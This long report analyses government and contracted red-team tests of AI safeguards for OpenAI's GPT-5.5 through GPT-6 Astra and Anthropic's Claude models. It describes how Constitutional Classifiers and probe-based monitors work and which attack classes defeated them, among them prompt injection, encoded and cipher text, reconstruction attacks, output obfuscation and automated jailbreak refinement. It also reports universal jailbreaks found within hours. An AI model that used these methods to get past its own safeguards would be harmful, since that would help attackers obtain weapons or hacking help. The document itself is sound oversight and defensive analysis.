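The cards for the next two models do not clearly change this picture. The contents list of OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) has separate headings for UK AISI's safeguards testing and its work on alignment and on monitorability (how well overseers can follow a model's reasoning), but none for CAISI. This omission is better evidence that the card reports no CAISI safeguard test than that it reports no CAISI capability results. The list shows only three levels of heading, and the GPT-5.5 card put CAISI's capability results at the fourth, so the later card could include similar results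 that its contents list doesn't show. UK AISI's safeguard test has a third-level heading, so a comparable CAISI test might be expected to have one too.

In the overview of its September 2026 GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI attributes its confidence in the model's resistance to jailbreaks partly to "rigorous internal and external jailbreak testing" but does not name any of the external testers. Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach the company's Critical level in cybersecurity, which means that with the right tools it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance.

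A missing entry in a system card does not show that CAISI left these models' safeguards untested. The center may have tested them and reported only to the government, delivered its results too late for the card, or found something that it or OpenAI preferred not to publish. It may also have left safeguards to its British counterpart, which would be a sensible use of a small staff. The ChatGPT Agent exploit, CAISI's most striking published result against an OpenAI product, came after launch, and OpenAI announced it in a post almost two months after that product's system card.

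### The voluntary framework and its withheld text

The American arrangements changed in 2026, when a June executive order from President Trump called for a voluntary framework that could give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but Lawfare's analysis, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026), treats the result as a licensing system in practice, as its title suggests.

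Thirty days of access could substantially improve safeguard testing. UK AISI's most thorough tier of tests takes several weeks, so a full month would allow one serious attempt to defeat the safeguards but leave little time for a patch and a retest. However, 30 days is the upper limit, and access does not guarantee that anyone will attack the safeguards. CAISI had early access to ChatGPT Agent, but its exploit came after launch.

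It is unclear whether the framework provides for safeguard tests, since the tests that the White House finalized in August measure hacking ability. The answer is presumably in the framework's unpublished text, as are the rules on who receives the results and whether anyone may publish them.

The Protect Democracy Project, an American nonprofit, requested the records on 7 August under the Freedom of Information Act and sued to get them. In mid-September the government gave the group 132 pages. The group passed them to Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and AI critic, who judged that they revealed the framework only "very partly" (Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*). The group then narrowed its request to the framework's text, the terms on which AI companies join a clearinghouse called GOLD EAGLE, the identity of the framework's "trusted partners",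 and the legal authority for the framework and the clearinghouse.

On 30 October the Office of the National Cyber Director, part of the White House, refused to release the records despite an agreement the two sides had reached in September, as The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported. According to the government's index, as detailed in Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), the office withheld all 30 records, totalling 60 pages, and maintained that it could not separate out any part for release. One of the records is a seven-page document dated 31 July 2026 and titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models". The government cited exemptions for it that protect classified information, information that other laws keep secret, and privileged internal documents.

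The refusal covers records of four bodies: the cyber director's office, the White House science office, the Treasury, and the Commerce Department's export-control bureau. NIST is not among them, so the index does not show what records CAISI holds or what part it plays in the framework.

The Associated Press reported on 8 November, in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), that CAISI had stopped publishing its research and that in August members of Congress had begun asking why. It had no permanent leader. A director hired in April lost the job within days, the replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST was filling in. The center is allocated $10 million a year, about one-eighth of UK AISI's budget.

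Two former officials, speaking anonymously, also told the Associated Press that the administration had recently asked the center's officials to report informally to a White House office. Some critics fear that findings could be altered or muted in deference to the industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money. ABC News cites no instance of a changed finding, and the White House did not answer specific questions about the center.

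Even if the center's work remains entirely independent, developers' accounts are harder to check while it publishes nothing. Readers have no official American account to compare with a developer's entry on CAISI's tests, and if a card has no such entry, they cannot tell whether CAISI tested the model.

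## Claude: outside tests of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

CAISI and UK AISI both attacked the same safeguard at Anthropic, Constitutional Classifiers, whereas they worked on different problems at OpenAI. These classifiers are models that screen conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They were Anthropic's main new protection against this kind of misuse when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. The company has since developed a cheaper and stronger version, and a similar system against cyberattacks. It has published many measurements from its own tests of these systems but few from CAISI's and UK AISI's tests.

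### How the classifiers work

The "constitution" is a written list of rules about what the classifiers should allow and block. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) gives the example of rules that allow recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas. Anthropic has Claude generate many sample requests and answers, some that the rules allow and some that they prohibit, then translates them into other languages and rewrites them in the style of known jailbreaks. It trains the classifiers on the results. If someone finds a new kind of attack, Anthropic can add examples of it and retrain the classifiers without changing Claude.

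The original version had two classifiers. One checked the user's request and the other checked Claude's answer as Claude produced it, so neither checked the whole exchange.

Anthropic first tested the system with 10,000 automatically generated jailbreak prompts. The classifiers reduced the share that succeeded against Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 86% to 4.4% and raised computing costs by 23.7%.

People were harder to stop than the automated prompts. In an early bounty programme, 183 participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more on a prototype, and none of them got it to answer all ten forbidden questions with a single jailbreak. But the prototype refused too many harmless requests to be practical. Anthropic then put an improved version online for a week in February 2025 and challenged the public to extract answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. It held for five days, but four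 participants got all eight answers during the last two.

Anthropic judged that only one of the four had used a universal jailbreak. It considered another borderline, partly because the attack needed significant changes for some of the questions. So under the contest's rules, someone could get every answer without finding a universal jailbreak.

UK AISI was involved by this time. Anthropic thanked the institute and two private companies, Haize Labs and Gray Swan, for attacking other prototypes, but published none of their findings.

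### Why Anthropic relied on them for Claude Opus 4

Anthropic's framework for catastrophic risks, the Responsible Scaling Policy, requires stricter protections for a model that could significantly help people with a basic scientific background to make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The company calls these protections AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), and also applies them when it can't rule out that a model has this ability. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), a redacted version of an internal document, explains why the company considered its protections sufficient. Anthropic interpreted the ASL-3 standard as requiring it to put significant obstacles in the most likely paths to harm, but not to block every path.

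Anthropic expected that a non-expert would need dozens of answers over weeks or months, and therefore a universal jailbreak. Many jailbreaks that defeated the trained refusals of most AI models were public in 2025, so the most likely path to harm was that someone would look one up and use it. Classifiers make this harder because a jailbreak that works on Claude must also get past a separate model trained to recognise such attacks. Anthropic also thought that few people would bother to attack classifiers that cover such a narrow range of topics, especially as customers with a legitimate need could apply for an exemption.

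Anthropic prepared for attacks that might get past the classifiers. It ran slower, more powerful classifiers over past traffic, paid up to $26,000 for a universal jailbreak, and hired firms to watch public forums and black markets. It also tested how quickly it could respond to new attacks. Training a classifier on variations of the earlier half of a collection of attacks cut the success rate of the later half from 11% to 0.53%. Building a new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes, but deploying it could take days. Anthropic concluded that highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks would generally be available on at most one day in every five to ten.

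That estimate depends on how hard it is to find a universal jailbreak and how quickly Anthropic can fix one, both of which outside testers can examine. It does not cover jailbreaks that someone finds and keeps private. Anthropic considered these unlikely to help an attacker, who would have to find one well before bounty hunters and other researchers did.

The evidence on the difficulty of finding a jailbreak came mostly from earlier classifiers. All four successful participants in the February challenge needed at least 33 hours, by Anthropic's estimate, and the average was 50. But the classifiers Anthropic planned to deploy were smaller and adjusted to refuse fewer harmless requests, and the company acknowledged they might be less robust. On a fixed set of attacks that had worked in bounty testing, the version it was preparing for release blocked 98.3%, compared with 93.1% for the earlier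 system. This is good evidence about those attacks, but weaker evidence about how the new classifiers would hold up against attackers who can study them and adapt.

Anthropic also wrote that internal teams and "external partners" had tested systems close to release. It did not name the partners in its account of the results. Red-teaming had found "a small number of potentially effective jailbreaks", most of which produced much poorer answers than an unprotected model would give. Anthropic said it had "effective remediations available for all of these". That wording does not make clear whether the fixes were in place when Claude Opus 4 came out.

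### Five groups of weakness

On 12 September 2025, the same day as OpenAI's post, Anthropic described what the two institutes had found. The institutes had tested several versions of the classifiers on models including Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 before release, and had found vulnerabilities before and after deployment. Anthropic gave five groups of examples.

| Class of weakness | Anthropic's response | State of repair in September 2025 |
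|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection, which uses hidden instructions to mislead the classifier | Patched the vulnerabilities | Reported as fixed |
| Encoded exchanges, in the form of a universal jailbreak | Restructured the safeguards | Reported as addressed for the whole class |
| Ciphers and character substitutions | Improved detection | Reported as blocked whatever the encoding |
| Disguised inputs and outputs, including universal jailbreaks | Improved filtering at the weak points | Improved, with no claim that the attacks now fail |
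| Automated refinement, which turned a weaker attack into an effective universal jailbreak | Using the result to improve the safeguards | Still in progress |

Anthropic's account is more informative than OpenAI's July statement that it had patched all seven of UK AISI's universal attacks, because Anthropic distinguished between kinds of response. For example, it restructured the safeguards to try to remove the weakness that made a whole family of attacks possible.

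Anthropic's claim that its detection systems could now recognise disguised content "regardless of encoding method" is harder to accept as written, because an attacker can always invent another encoding. It is safer to assume that detection now works on the encodings Anthropic tried and many similar ones.

Automated refinement may be the most worrying of the five. Testers built a system that could start from a mediocre jailbreak and improve it step by step, so blocking its latest jailbreak does not stop it from making another. Anthropic called the resulting universal jailbreak recent. It did not say that the jailbreak had been fixed, or whether it worked against the classifiers then protecting the public version of Claude.

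Anthropic gave no total for the vulnerabilities. Its examples include one universal jailbreak based on encoding, more than one based on disguised text, and one from automated refinement, which makes at least four unless the groups overlap. In May, the company wrote that intensive red-teaming had found only a very small number of highly effective universal jailbreaks. The two accounts are compatible, since the institutes may have made most of their discoveries after May, and some of their jailbreaks may have produced poor answers. The September account includes no dates or quality scores to confirm either possibility.

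It also omits the hours of work and which institute found what, attributing everything to "government red-teamers". It gives no retest result for any of the five groups. Anthropic says it kept giving the institutes access to its latest systems, so they could have checked the repairs and quite possibly did, but Anthropic is readers' only source for the state of each repair.

As at OpenAI, the testers had far more help than an ordinary attacker. They could see the classifiers' scores as they worked and had documents on the architecture, known vulnerabilities and the specific requests the policy prohibits. Anthropic also supplied versions ranging from unprotected to fully protected, so testers could develop an attack on an easy target and then adapt it to harder ones.

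In May, Anthropic had estimated that it could often fix a jailbreak in one to ten days, but that an attack exposing a fundamental weakness might take weeks or months. The need for a redesign suggests that the encoded jailbreak belonged to the slower group. If this universal jailbreak had become public, it could have remained effective for much longer than ten days, unless Anthropic had taken emergency measures with serious downsides, which it had said it would consider. The institutes kept the jailbreak private, so this didn't happen.

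### The successor, and what counts as a universal jailbreak

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Anthropic researchers (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, January 2026) describe a new version of the classifiers that addresses some of the same weaknesses. They identify two classes of attack that defeated the old version. Reconstruction attacks split harmful information into harmless-looking pieces and have the model reassemble it. Output obfuscation disguises the answer, sometimes in a way that nobody could understand without seeing the request. Both exploit the gap between the two original classifiers.

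The researchers therefore replaced them with an "exchange classifier", which reads the answer together with the request. This change is probably related to the redesign that Anthropic reported in September, but neither account confirms it. The exchange classifier needed 50% more compute, so the researchers added a first stage that uses less compute to screen every exchange and sends only suspicious ones to the exchange classifier.

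In the final version, the first stage is a linear probe. As Claude produces an answer, its network computes large sets of numbers called activations. The probe multiplies these by learned weights and adds them up to get a score for how harmful the exchange appears. This costs almost nothing, because Claude has to compute the activations anyway. If the score passes a threshold, as it did for about 5.5% of ordinary traffic, a separate classifier also scores the exchange. The system then combines the two:

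final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

The probe and the classifier work better together than alone because they tend to make different mistakes. In a month-long trial on real traffic, the combined system flagged 0.05% of requests, and it used about a fortieth as much compute as the exchange classifier alone.

To measure the robustness of four designs, Anthropic gave red-teamers eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An attack succeeded on a question if the resulting answer scored at least half as high as an unprotected model's answer on a list of key details. An attack that succeeded on more than five questions counted as a "high-risk vulnerability".

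| Design | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Universal jailbreaks (all eight questions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original two classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 4 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 1 |
| Two-stage version without a probe | 569,000 | 5 | None in the bounty programme |
| Final version with a probe | 198,000 | 1 | None |

Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final version. It is substantially stronger than the original design, but the evidence that it is stronger than the two-stage version is much weaker. Red-teamers found one high-risk vulnerability in 198,000 attempts, when one or two would be expected at the two-stage version's rate.

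The claim that nobody found a universal jailbreak depends on defining one as a jailbreak that gets answers to all eight questions. In a footnote, Cunningham and colleagues also give a looser definition, which requires a jailbreak to work consistently on only a majority of the questions. The single high-risk vulnerability worked on at least six of the eight, so it seems to meet that definition. The ASL-3 report also referred to "the majority of questions within a domain", though it required the answers to be detailed and accurate. Someone planning an attack might manage without the other two answers, or find them elsewhere.

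The testers took part in Anthropic's bounty programme, which the company HackerOne helped to run. Anthropic paid them up to $35,000, chose the questions and graded the answers with language models. The testers were outsiders with a strong incentive to succeed, but the figures are Anthropic's own. Cunningham and colleagues thank UK AISI, CAISI and FAR.AI, which later examined Claude Fable 5, for attacking various versions, but do not report what these groups found.

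According to another footnote, experts working outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage version, with substantial effort and automated tools. Participants in the programme had made 569,000 attempts without finding one. The paper doesn't name the experts or say whether they also attacked the final version. Their methods resemble the automated refinement that the government testers used in 2025, but other skilled teams could have built similar tools.

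Anthropic wrote in its web summary of the research that "no red-teamer has yet discovered a universal jailbreak". It left out both qualifications, the eight-question requirement and the experts' success against the previous design.

### UK AISI's interim findings on Claude Fable 5

By the summer of 2026, Anthropic was using similar classifiers against cyberattacks. On 9 June it released a new model in two forms: Claude Fable 5 for the public, and Claude Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, for a small group of vetted partners. Fable 5's cyber safeguards have the same two stages, a probe and a separate classifier. On most of Anthropic's products, a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers the requests that this system blocks.

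Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models quotes a statement from UK AISI, whereas OpenAI's and Anthropic's 2025 accounts paraphrased the institute. Anthropic gave the institute's testers the final launch version of the cyber safeguards. "Within a few hours of access", they developed a jailbreak that got answers to individual questions about offensive hacking, such as finding and exploiting vulnerabilities.

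After about two more days, the testers had extended the jailbreak to longer tasks in which the model acts as an agent and uses software tools. The jailbreak sometimes allowed several malicious steps in a row, but the testers could not reliably get the model to complete a long task. They were still modifying the attack and thought it might yet succeed.

UK AISI warned readers not to use these times to compare the strength of Fable 5's safeguards with others, because the results were interim, the testing period was short, and the institute had to adapt its methods to long agent tasks. The caution is reasonable, since the times could make the safeguards look stronger or weaker than they were. The testers might have progressed faster with established methods, or the last step might have proved much harder than those before it.

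The findings are still hard to reconcile with the more confident parts of Anthropic's summary. The company wrote that breaking the cyber safeguards was "extremely difficult (though not impossible)" and that it expected the classifiers to withstand "several days of continuous attack by top red team experts". But UK AISI had a partial success within hours. Anthropic's claim is defensible if it refers only to universal jailbreaks that unlock long offensive tasks, which the company considers the main route to widespread abuse, but it is too strong as a description of the safeguards as a whole.

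In the card, Anthropic reported no fix for the jailbreak. It said testing was still under way at release and that it planned to improve the system over time. As far as the public record shows, Fable 5 went on sale while a government team had a working method for getting answers to individual hacking questions.

In a public bounty programme run with Gray Swan, participants attacked Opus 4.8, which had safeguards similar to Fable 5's. They made roughly 100,000 attempts over perhaps 1,000 hours. They found no universal jailbreak and only two that worked on a specific task. In a smaller private competition on Fable 5 itself, none of the 2,000 submissions succeeded.

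Anthropic noted that the participants had no API access to the model, which ruled out highly automated attacks, and could not return to an earlier point in a conversation after being blocked. These restrictions may explain much of the difference from UK AISI's result, since UK AISI combined manual and automated methods with advice from cybersecurity experts.

Four other outside groups contributed results. Most of their work was also on the modified Opus 4.8.

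- Trajectory Labs found one strategy that exploited a vulnerability in the Firefox browser. It had developed the strategy on an earlier version of the safeguards and needed five days to adapt it to the launch configuration. It spent about five more days on a published technique called Boundary Point Jailbreaking, without finding a universal jailbreak.
- 10a Labs spent about 20 hours trying to get help with ransomware, and failed.
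- ALICE found that the classifiers blocked borderline requests inconsistently, but it could not get the model to complete any of the tasks.
- An unnamed partner tested the launch version with 30 public jailbreaks and found that Fable 5 complied with none of its harmful single-question requests.

With single questions put to the launch version, the unnamed partner had a 0% success rate, while UK AISI succeeded within hours. The results probably differ because the partner used public jailbreaks, which a developer can train against, while UK AISI made a new one.

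All these attacks targeted the cyber safeguards. Fable 5 also has classifiers for biology and chemistry, but the card's contents list has no heading for outside attacks on those classifiers.

### The Amazon report and CAISI's verdict

Three days after the release, the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using the two models. Anthropic could not verify its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Using it, they got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

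CNAS (2026), an American think tank, wrote on 26 June that the jailbreak's severity was still contested. It said the Commerce Department acted after Anthropic did not immediately fix the jailbreak and disable access to the model. Anthropic had called the problem potentially narrow and said it had received only verbal evidence. Officials said the report came from a "highly credible trusted partner".

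Anthropic later tested other models and found that several less capable ones could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried could write the same demonstration. If those results are right, the bypass gave attackers little they could not get elsewhere. But the tests are weaker evidence about what else the technique might have extracted from Fable 5 than about the value of the outputs in Amazon's report.

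Anthropic trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless coding requests. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and access returned the next day. Anthropic also said that CAISI researchers had tested both the old and the new safeguards and "agree that they are extraordinarily strong".

This comes closest to an independent retest among the 2025 and 2026 Anthropic accounts discussed here, because someone other than the developer examined the system before and after the change. The account still gives readers only weak evidence. Anthropic does not say whether CAISI tried the Amazon technique on the new classifier, or who measured the 99%. It says it reviewed the report with Amazon, but not that Amazon's researchers tried to break the new version. Anthropic reports CAISI's verdict without a number, a method or a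 quotation from the center. The government's decision to lift the controls suggests that officials were satisfied, although they may have had other reasons.

In the same post, Anthropic promised government partners early access to the models that most advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. It also promised to share the safeguards it builds after significant jailbreaks so that others could test them independently. If Anthropic keeps this promise and publishes the results, readers will no longer have to rely on its own account of whether a fix worked.

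### Contracted tests and a new severity scale

The next two cards in this series contain less about government tests of safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, names UK AISI in headings for tests of cyber capabilities and alignment. Under safeguards, the contents list has only internal testing and "Additional external testing". Opus 5's cyber safeguards match Fable 5's except that they let all users look for vulnerabilities in source code.

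Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, reports no government test in its section on safeguard robustness. It also does not say whether UK AISI's unfinished attack on Fable 5 eventually succeeded. UK AISI or CAISI may have tested Fable 5.1 without being mentioned there. But Anthropic described the new models as having the strongest cyber capabilities of any it had released, and it had promised government partners early access in that situation.

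The section relies instead on contracted testers. 10a Labs sent more than 6,700 prompts and got no response that it could turn into a weapon. Gray Swan used an automated attacker on 100 harmful questions and 100 dual-use questions, whose answers could be put to good or bad use. It got useful information on two of the dual-use questions and none of the harmful ones. It also got no working exploit in a separate set of 24 scenarios involving known vulnerabilities.

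Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours on tasks that required a working exploit for a publicly documented vulnerability. It found no universal jailbreak but reported 11 candidate breaks. Anthropic reviewed the transcripts and decided that none of the 11 got Fable 5.1 to do anything its policy prohibits. In one, the model found and repaired a vulnerability, which is allowed. In the other ten, the testers split the task into requests that were each acceptable on their own. Six of those sessions produced no working exploit, and in the other four a less capable model supplied the critical steps.

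Anthropic's reading is defensible, because a safeguard that blocked every harmless piece of a possible attack would also block a lot of ordinary programming. However, the four exploits still exist, and Fable 5.1 did part of the work. Anthropic wrote that it expects less capable models to do about as well without help, but it did not report testing this. It also did not say whether Trajectory Labs agreed with the reclassification.

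After the dispute over the Amazon report, Anthropic proposed a scale for rating cyber jailbreaks from 0 (no consequence) to 4 (critical). The score depends on how much capability an attacker gains beyond existing tools, how many kinds of task the jailbreak works on, how little effort it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily an attacker could get hold of it. Anthropic used this scale for its overall conclusion about Fable 5.1 in the September card, where it said it had found no evidence of a critical jailbreak for Fable 5.1, Fable 5 or Opus 5.

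That is a weaker statement than Anthropic's claim on 30 June that nobody had discovered a universal jailbreak for Fable 5. On the new scale, a jailbreak that a trusted tester keeps confidential scores zero for how easily an attacker could obtain it. This rule is reasonable because confidentiality reduces the immediate danger. But it also lowers the total score of anything that UK AISI finds and reports privately, although Anthropic can raise the final rating at its discretion. UK AISI could therefore have completed its universal jailbreak of Fable 5 over the summer without making Anthropic's September statement false.

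## GPT-5.5: a fix the UK institute could not check

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 seven weeks before Anthropic released Claude Fable 5. UK AISI had also broken GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards. OpenAI then changed the safeguards, but the institute could not check the final version because of a configuration issue in the copy it received. OpenAI describes this in four sentences of the GPT-5.5 system card, which it published on 23 April 2026.

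OpenAI classified GPT-5.5's cybersecurity capability as High, one level below Critical. The security company Irregular tested the model's capabilities and found that GPT-5.5 gave "significant uplift" to novice and moderately skilled operators in tasks such as finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Whether ordinary customers could get that help for an attack depended on the safeguards.

### The layers around GPT-5.5

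OpenAI trained GPT-5.5 to refuse requests that clearly enable harm, such as deploying malware or stealing credentials. It also blocked high-risk cyber content with a pair of monitors arranged much like those that screened ChatGPT Agent for biological content.

Defenders need some of the same help as attackers, so OpenAI gives customers it has verified more permissive access through its Trusted Access for Cyber programme. For everyone else, the monitors also block some dual-use work, such as using agents to search for vulnerabilities at scale.

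OpenAI published little about how well each layer performs. On difficult examples from real traffic, GPT-5.5 followed the cyber policy 92.8% of the time and GPT-5.4 did 96.4% of the time, so GPT-5.5 failed twice as often. But the examples include legitimate requests as well as prohibited ones, so some of the failures may be needless refusals. OpenAI gives no figure for how much prohibited content the two monitors catch.

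### A universal jailbreak in six hours

UK AISI's jailbreak got prohibited content from the system on every malicious cyber query that OpenAI supplied. It also worked in multi-turn agentic settings, where the model can use tools and work through a task over many exchanges, as it would need to in a real intrusion.

OpenAI reports that the jailbroken model produced content that OpenAI's policy prohibits, but it doesn't report that the model completed an attack. It also doesn't compare the answers with those of a model that refuses less often, although UK AISI had one for its capability tests. The jailbreak may have given access to all of GPT-5.5's hacking ability or only part of it.

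The attack took "six hours of expert red-teaming" to develop. This could mean one expert working for six hours or three working for two hours each. OpenAI also does not say what the testers could see, or whether it had exempted them from account bans, as it did in 2025. If they had similar privileges this time, an outsider would probably have needed longer. The institute had also been practising on OpenAI's safeguards since May 2025.

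Even so, six hours is short enough to weaken OpenAI's 2025 argument that moderation flags would expose an attacker still developing a universal jailbreak. To interrupt such an attack during development, OpenAI would have to notice the flags and act on them the same day. According to the card, OpenAI may respond to a suspicious account with anything from extra monitoring to a ban, and people review only certain cases. OpenAI doesn't report how quickly it responds or how many flags UK AISI set off.

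### What success on every query measures

OpenAI chose the queries and has not published their number or topics. The perfect score means the jailbreak worked on every query in the set, but how well that result extends to other queries depends partly on how many the set contained.

If the queries were a random sample of everything the policy prohibits, a jailbreak that works on a share *p* of all prohibited queries would work on all *n* sampled queries with probability *p*ⁿ. Setting that probability to 5% gives the lowest *p* reasonably compatible with success on every query. It is about 74% for 10 queries, 94% for 50 and 97% for 100.

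The real set was almost certainly not a random sample. OpenAI may have picked flagrant requests, because nobody would dispute that the system should block them. These should be the easiest requests for monitors to detect, so failing on all of them would be a bad sign. But such a set would not test borderline areas, including the dual-use work that OpenAI reserves for verified customers. The testers may also have developed the jailbreak on the same queries they used to score it, which would make a perfect score easier to get.

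A handful of queries would be enough to establish the flaw, so these limits do not cast doubt on it. However, they would also apply to a retest. Even if the updated safeguards blocked every query in the set, they might still allow others that OpenAI had not thought to include.

### The flaw, the changes and their effect

A reader of the card could conclude that the safeguards had a flaw, that OpenAI changed them, and that the changes worked. Only the first of these claims has outside support. By the day after release, UK AISI had confirmed the finding in its own words, which Shakeel Hashim quoted in Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). This is an improvement on 2025, when the institute's post on its work with OpenAI contained no findings.

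The evidence for the changes comes from OpenAI, which wrote that it "made several updates to the safeguard stack". Press reports of the institute's account also mention the updates, but UK AISI had no working copy of the final configuration and presumably learned of them from OpenAI. OpenAI very likely changed something, but it doesn't specify which layers, or whether it removed the underlying weakness or only trained a monitor to recognise this attack.

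In April 2026, OpenAI reported updates but did not say that they stopped the jailbreak, although in 2025 it had described particular attacks as patched or being patched. Its internal safety advisory group nevertheless found that the cyber safeguards "sufficiently minimize the associated risks". The group had an internal version of the report, but OpenAI doesn't disclose whether the group knew that the institute had been unable to check the updates.

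In the card's next entry, OpenAI says the launch configuration blocked all verified high-severity cyber jailbreaks "from these campaigns", meaning its external red-teaming campaigns. This does not confirm the fix, because UK AISI's test has a separate entry and OpenAI does not say that it tried the institute's jailbreak in those campaigns. Transformer cited this result right after writing that OpenAI "claims to have addressed the issue", which is a stronger claim than OpenAI makes in the card.

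The configuration issue could have taken several forms. A successful attack would have revealed nothing about the launch configuration if the copy lacked one of the new protections, and neither would a failed attack if the copy blocked far more than the public product would. In either case, UK AISI's second attempt gave no usable result, so it did not show that the fix had failed. OpenAI provided the copy, so the mistake was probably its own, though it doesn't say so.

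OpenAI also does not explain why it released the model before giving UK AISI a corrected copy. The testers already had the jailbreak, so trying it again would probably have taken much less than six hours, though a proper search for variants could have taken days. There may have been time for this, since SecureBio, a nonprofit that tested GPT-5.5's biological capabilities, began work on pre-release versions on 2 April, three weeks before the launch. But OpenAI gives no dates for UK AISI's work, and the institute may have reported the jailbreak shortly before the launch.

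OpenAI deserves credit for disclosing that UK AISI could not verify the fix. Its 2025 accounts did not make clear whether the institute had retested particular fixes.

Commentators drew different conclusions from the disclosure. Hashim argued that the public had only OpenAI's word that GPT-5.5 was safe to release, and that neither OpenAI nor any other developer should make that decision alone. He acknowledged that the new safeguards might be robust, and that monitoring and bans added some protection. His argument applies even if the fix worked, and it is hard to rebut from the published evidence because the public also learned of the other tests of the launch configuration through OpenAI.

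In *GPT 5.5*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, reasoned that if UK AISI could break through in six hours, a similar team would probably need only modestly more time after OpenAI fixed what the institute found. That is a sensible default, since the institute had kept finding new attacks through several rounds of patching in 2025. It could be too pessimistic if the jailbreak relied on one faulty component that OpenAI has since replaced. A retest could have shown whether the forecast was too pessimistic.

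### No published retest

OpenAI had an early opportunity to add a result when it updated the card on 24 April, but it left the paragraph on UK AISI's safeguard test unchanged in the web edition. OpenAI says the update added information about safeguards for GPT-5.5 in the API. The new text describes how OpenAI works with business customers whose products involve a lot of cybersecurity work. In some cases, OpenAI keeps customer content that its classifiers flag as a severe risk so that its teams can investigate. In others, it works with the customers to share information about threats.

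The update also makes it less clear what "the final configuration" means. Protections may differ between ChatGPT and the API, so a retest of one might not cover the other.

No later retest of GPT-5.5 by UK AISI appears in the updated card or in the press coverage discussed below, though the institute may have done one privately. OpenAI ended its entry by saying it "remains committed to working with UK AISI on safeguards", but this is not a promise to have the institute check this fix.

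### The press reports a week later

UK AISI published its evaluation of GPT-5.5 on 30 April, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). Two other reports on the safeguard test match OpenAI's card on the main facts. A universal jailbreak worked on all the queries, including in agentic settings, and the institute could not verify the updates that followed. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* is the closer of the two to OpenAI's wording.

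The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* differs from OpenAI's account in two places. It puts the configuration issue in "the deployed version", which would mean that the public product had the fault. OpenAI placed it only in "the version provided" to UK AISI. A subheading also says the jailbreak "bypassed every safeguard". OpenAI's account does not go that far, because it doesn't list the safeguard layers active during the test, which may not have included account enforcement.

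The capability figures do differ between the card and the later reports.

| UK AISI's capability results | OpenAI's card, 23 April | Press reports of the institute's account |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, full completions of a 32-step attack simulation | 1 of 10 attempts | 2 of 10 attempts |
| GPT-5.5, average success on expert tasks | 66.7% ± 15.9 points | 71.4% |
| GPT-5.4, average success on expert tasks | 52.4% ± 19.2 points | 52.4% |
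| GPT-5.5's rank by average success on expert tasks | Second | First |

In the simulation, the model starts without credentials on a network of about 20 machines and has to reach a protected database. UK AISI estimates this would take a human expert about 20 hours. The expert tasks are separate, shorter problems in areas such as reverse engineering and exploit development.

The GPT-5.4 figure is the same in both accounts, so both probably report the share of single attempts that succeed. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model then available only to selected organisations, scored 68.6% on that measure. This is between the two figures for GPT-5.5, which explains the change in rank. The number 71.4% also appears in OpenAI's card, but as the share of expert tasks that GPT-5.4 solved at least once in five attempts.

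None of these sources explains why GPT-5.5's results changed. The institute might have run a new set of attempts, tested a different version of the model or scored the same attempts differently. It cannot simply have added new attempts to the original ten, because both simulation results are out of ten.

The differences are too small to affect the assessment of the model. OpenAI does not give the number of expert tasks, but its percentages and margins of error fit a set of 21 tasks with five attempts at each. If that is right, the higher score reflects five more successes in 105 attempts. One extra success in ten runs of the simulation could easily be chance. GPT-5.5's results are no longer near the frontier in any case. In December 2026, *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten the hardest attack simulation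 UK AISI had built.

News coverage could also give the capability results without the safeguard result. On 5 May, Axios reported that GPT-5.5 had succeeded twice in the simulation and reassured readers that the model's powerful cyber capabilities "aren't available to everyone", partly because OpenAI had put strict guardrails on the public versions. The article did not mention that UK AISI had found a way past OpenAI's guardrails in six hours, or that the institute had been unable to check the fix.

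## GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra: repeated universal jailbreaks and the response

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 eleven weeks after GPT-5.5, which had safeguard updates that UK AISI could not check. GPT-5.6 is a family of three models: Sol, the most capable, and the cheaper Terra and Luna. This time UK AISI attacked the safeguards in several rounds, and OpenAI strengthened them in response. The institute found universal jailbreaks for hacking requests in every round before the general release on 9 July 2026. OpenAI released the models anyway, arguing that its other protections would stop a jailbreak from leading to severe harm. In September it released GPT-6 Astra, which is far better at hacking and, by OpenAI's measurements, has much stronger refusals.

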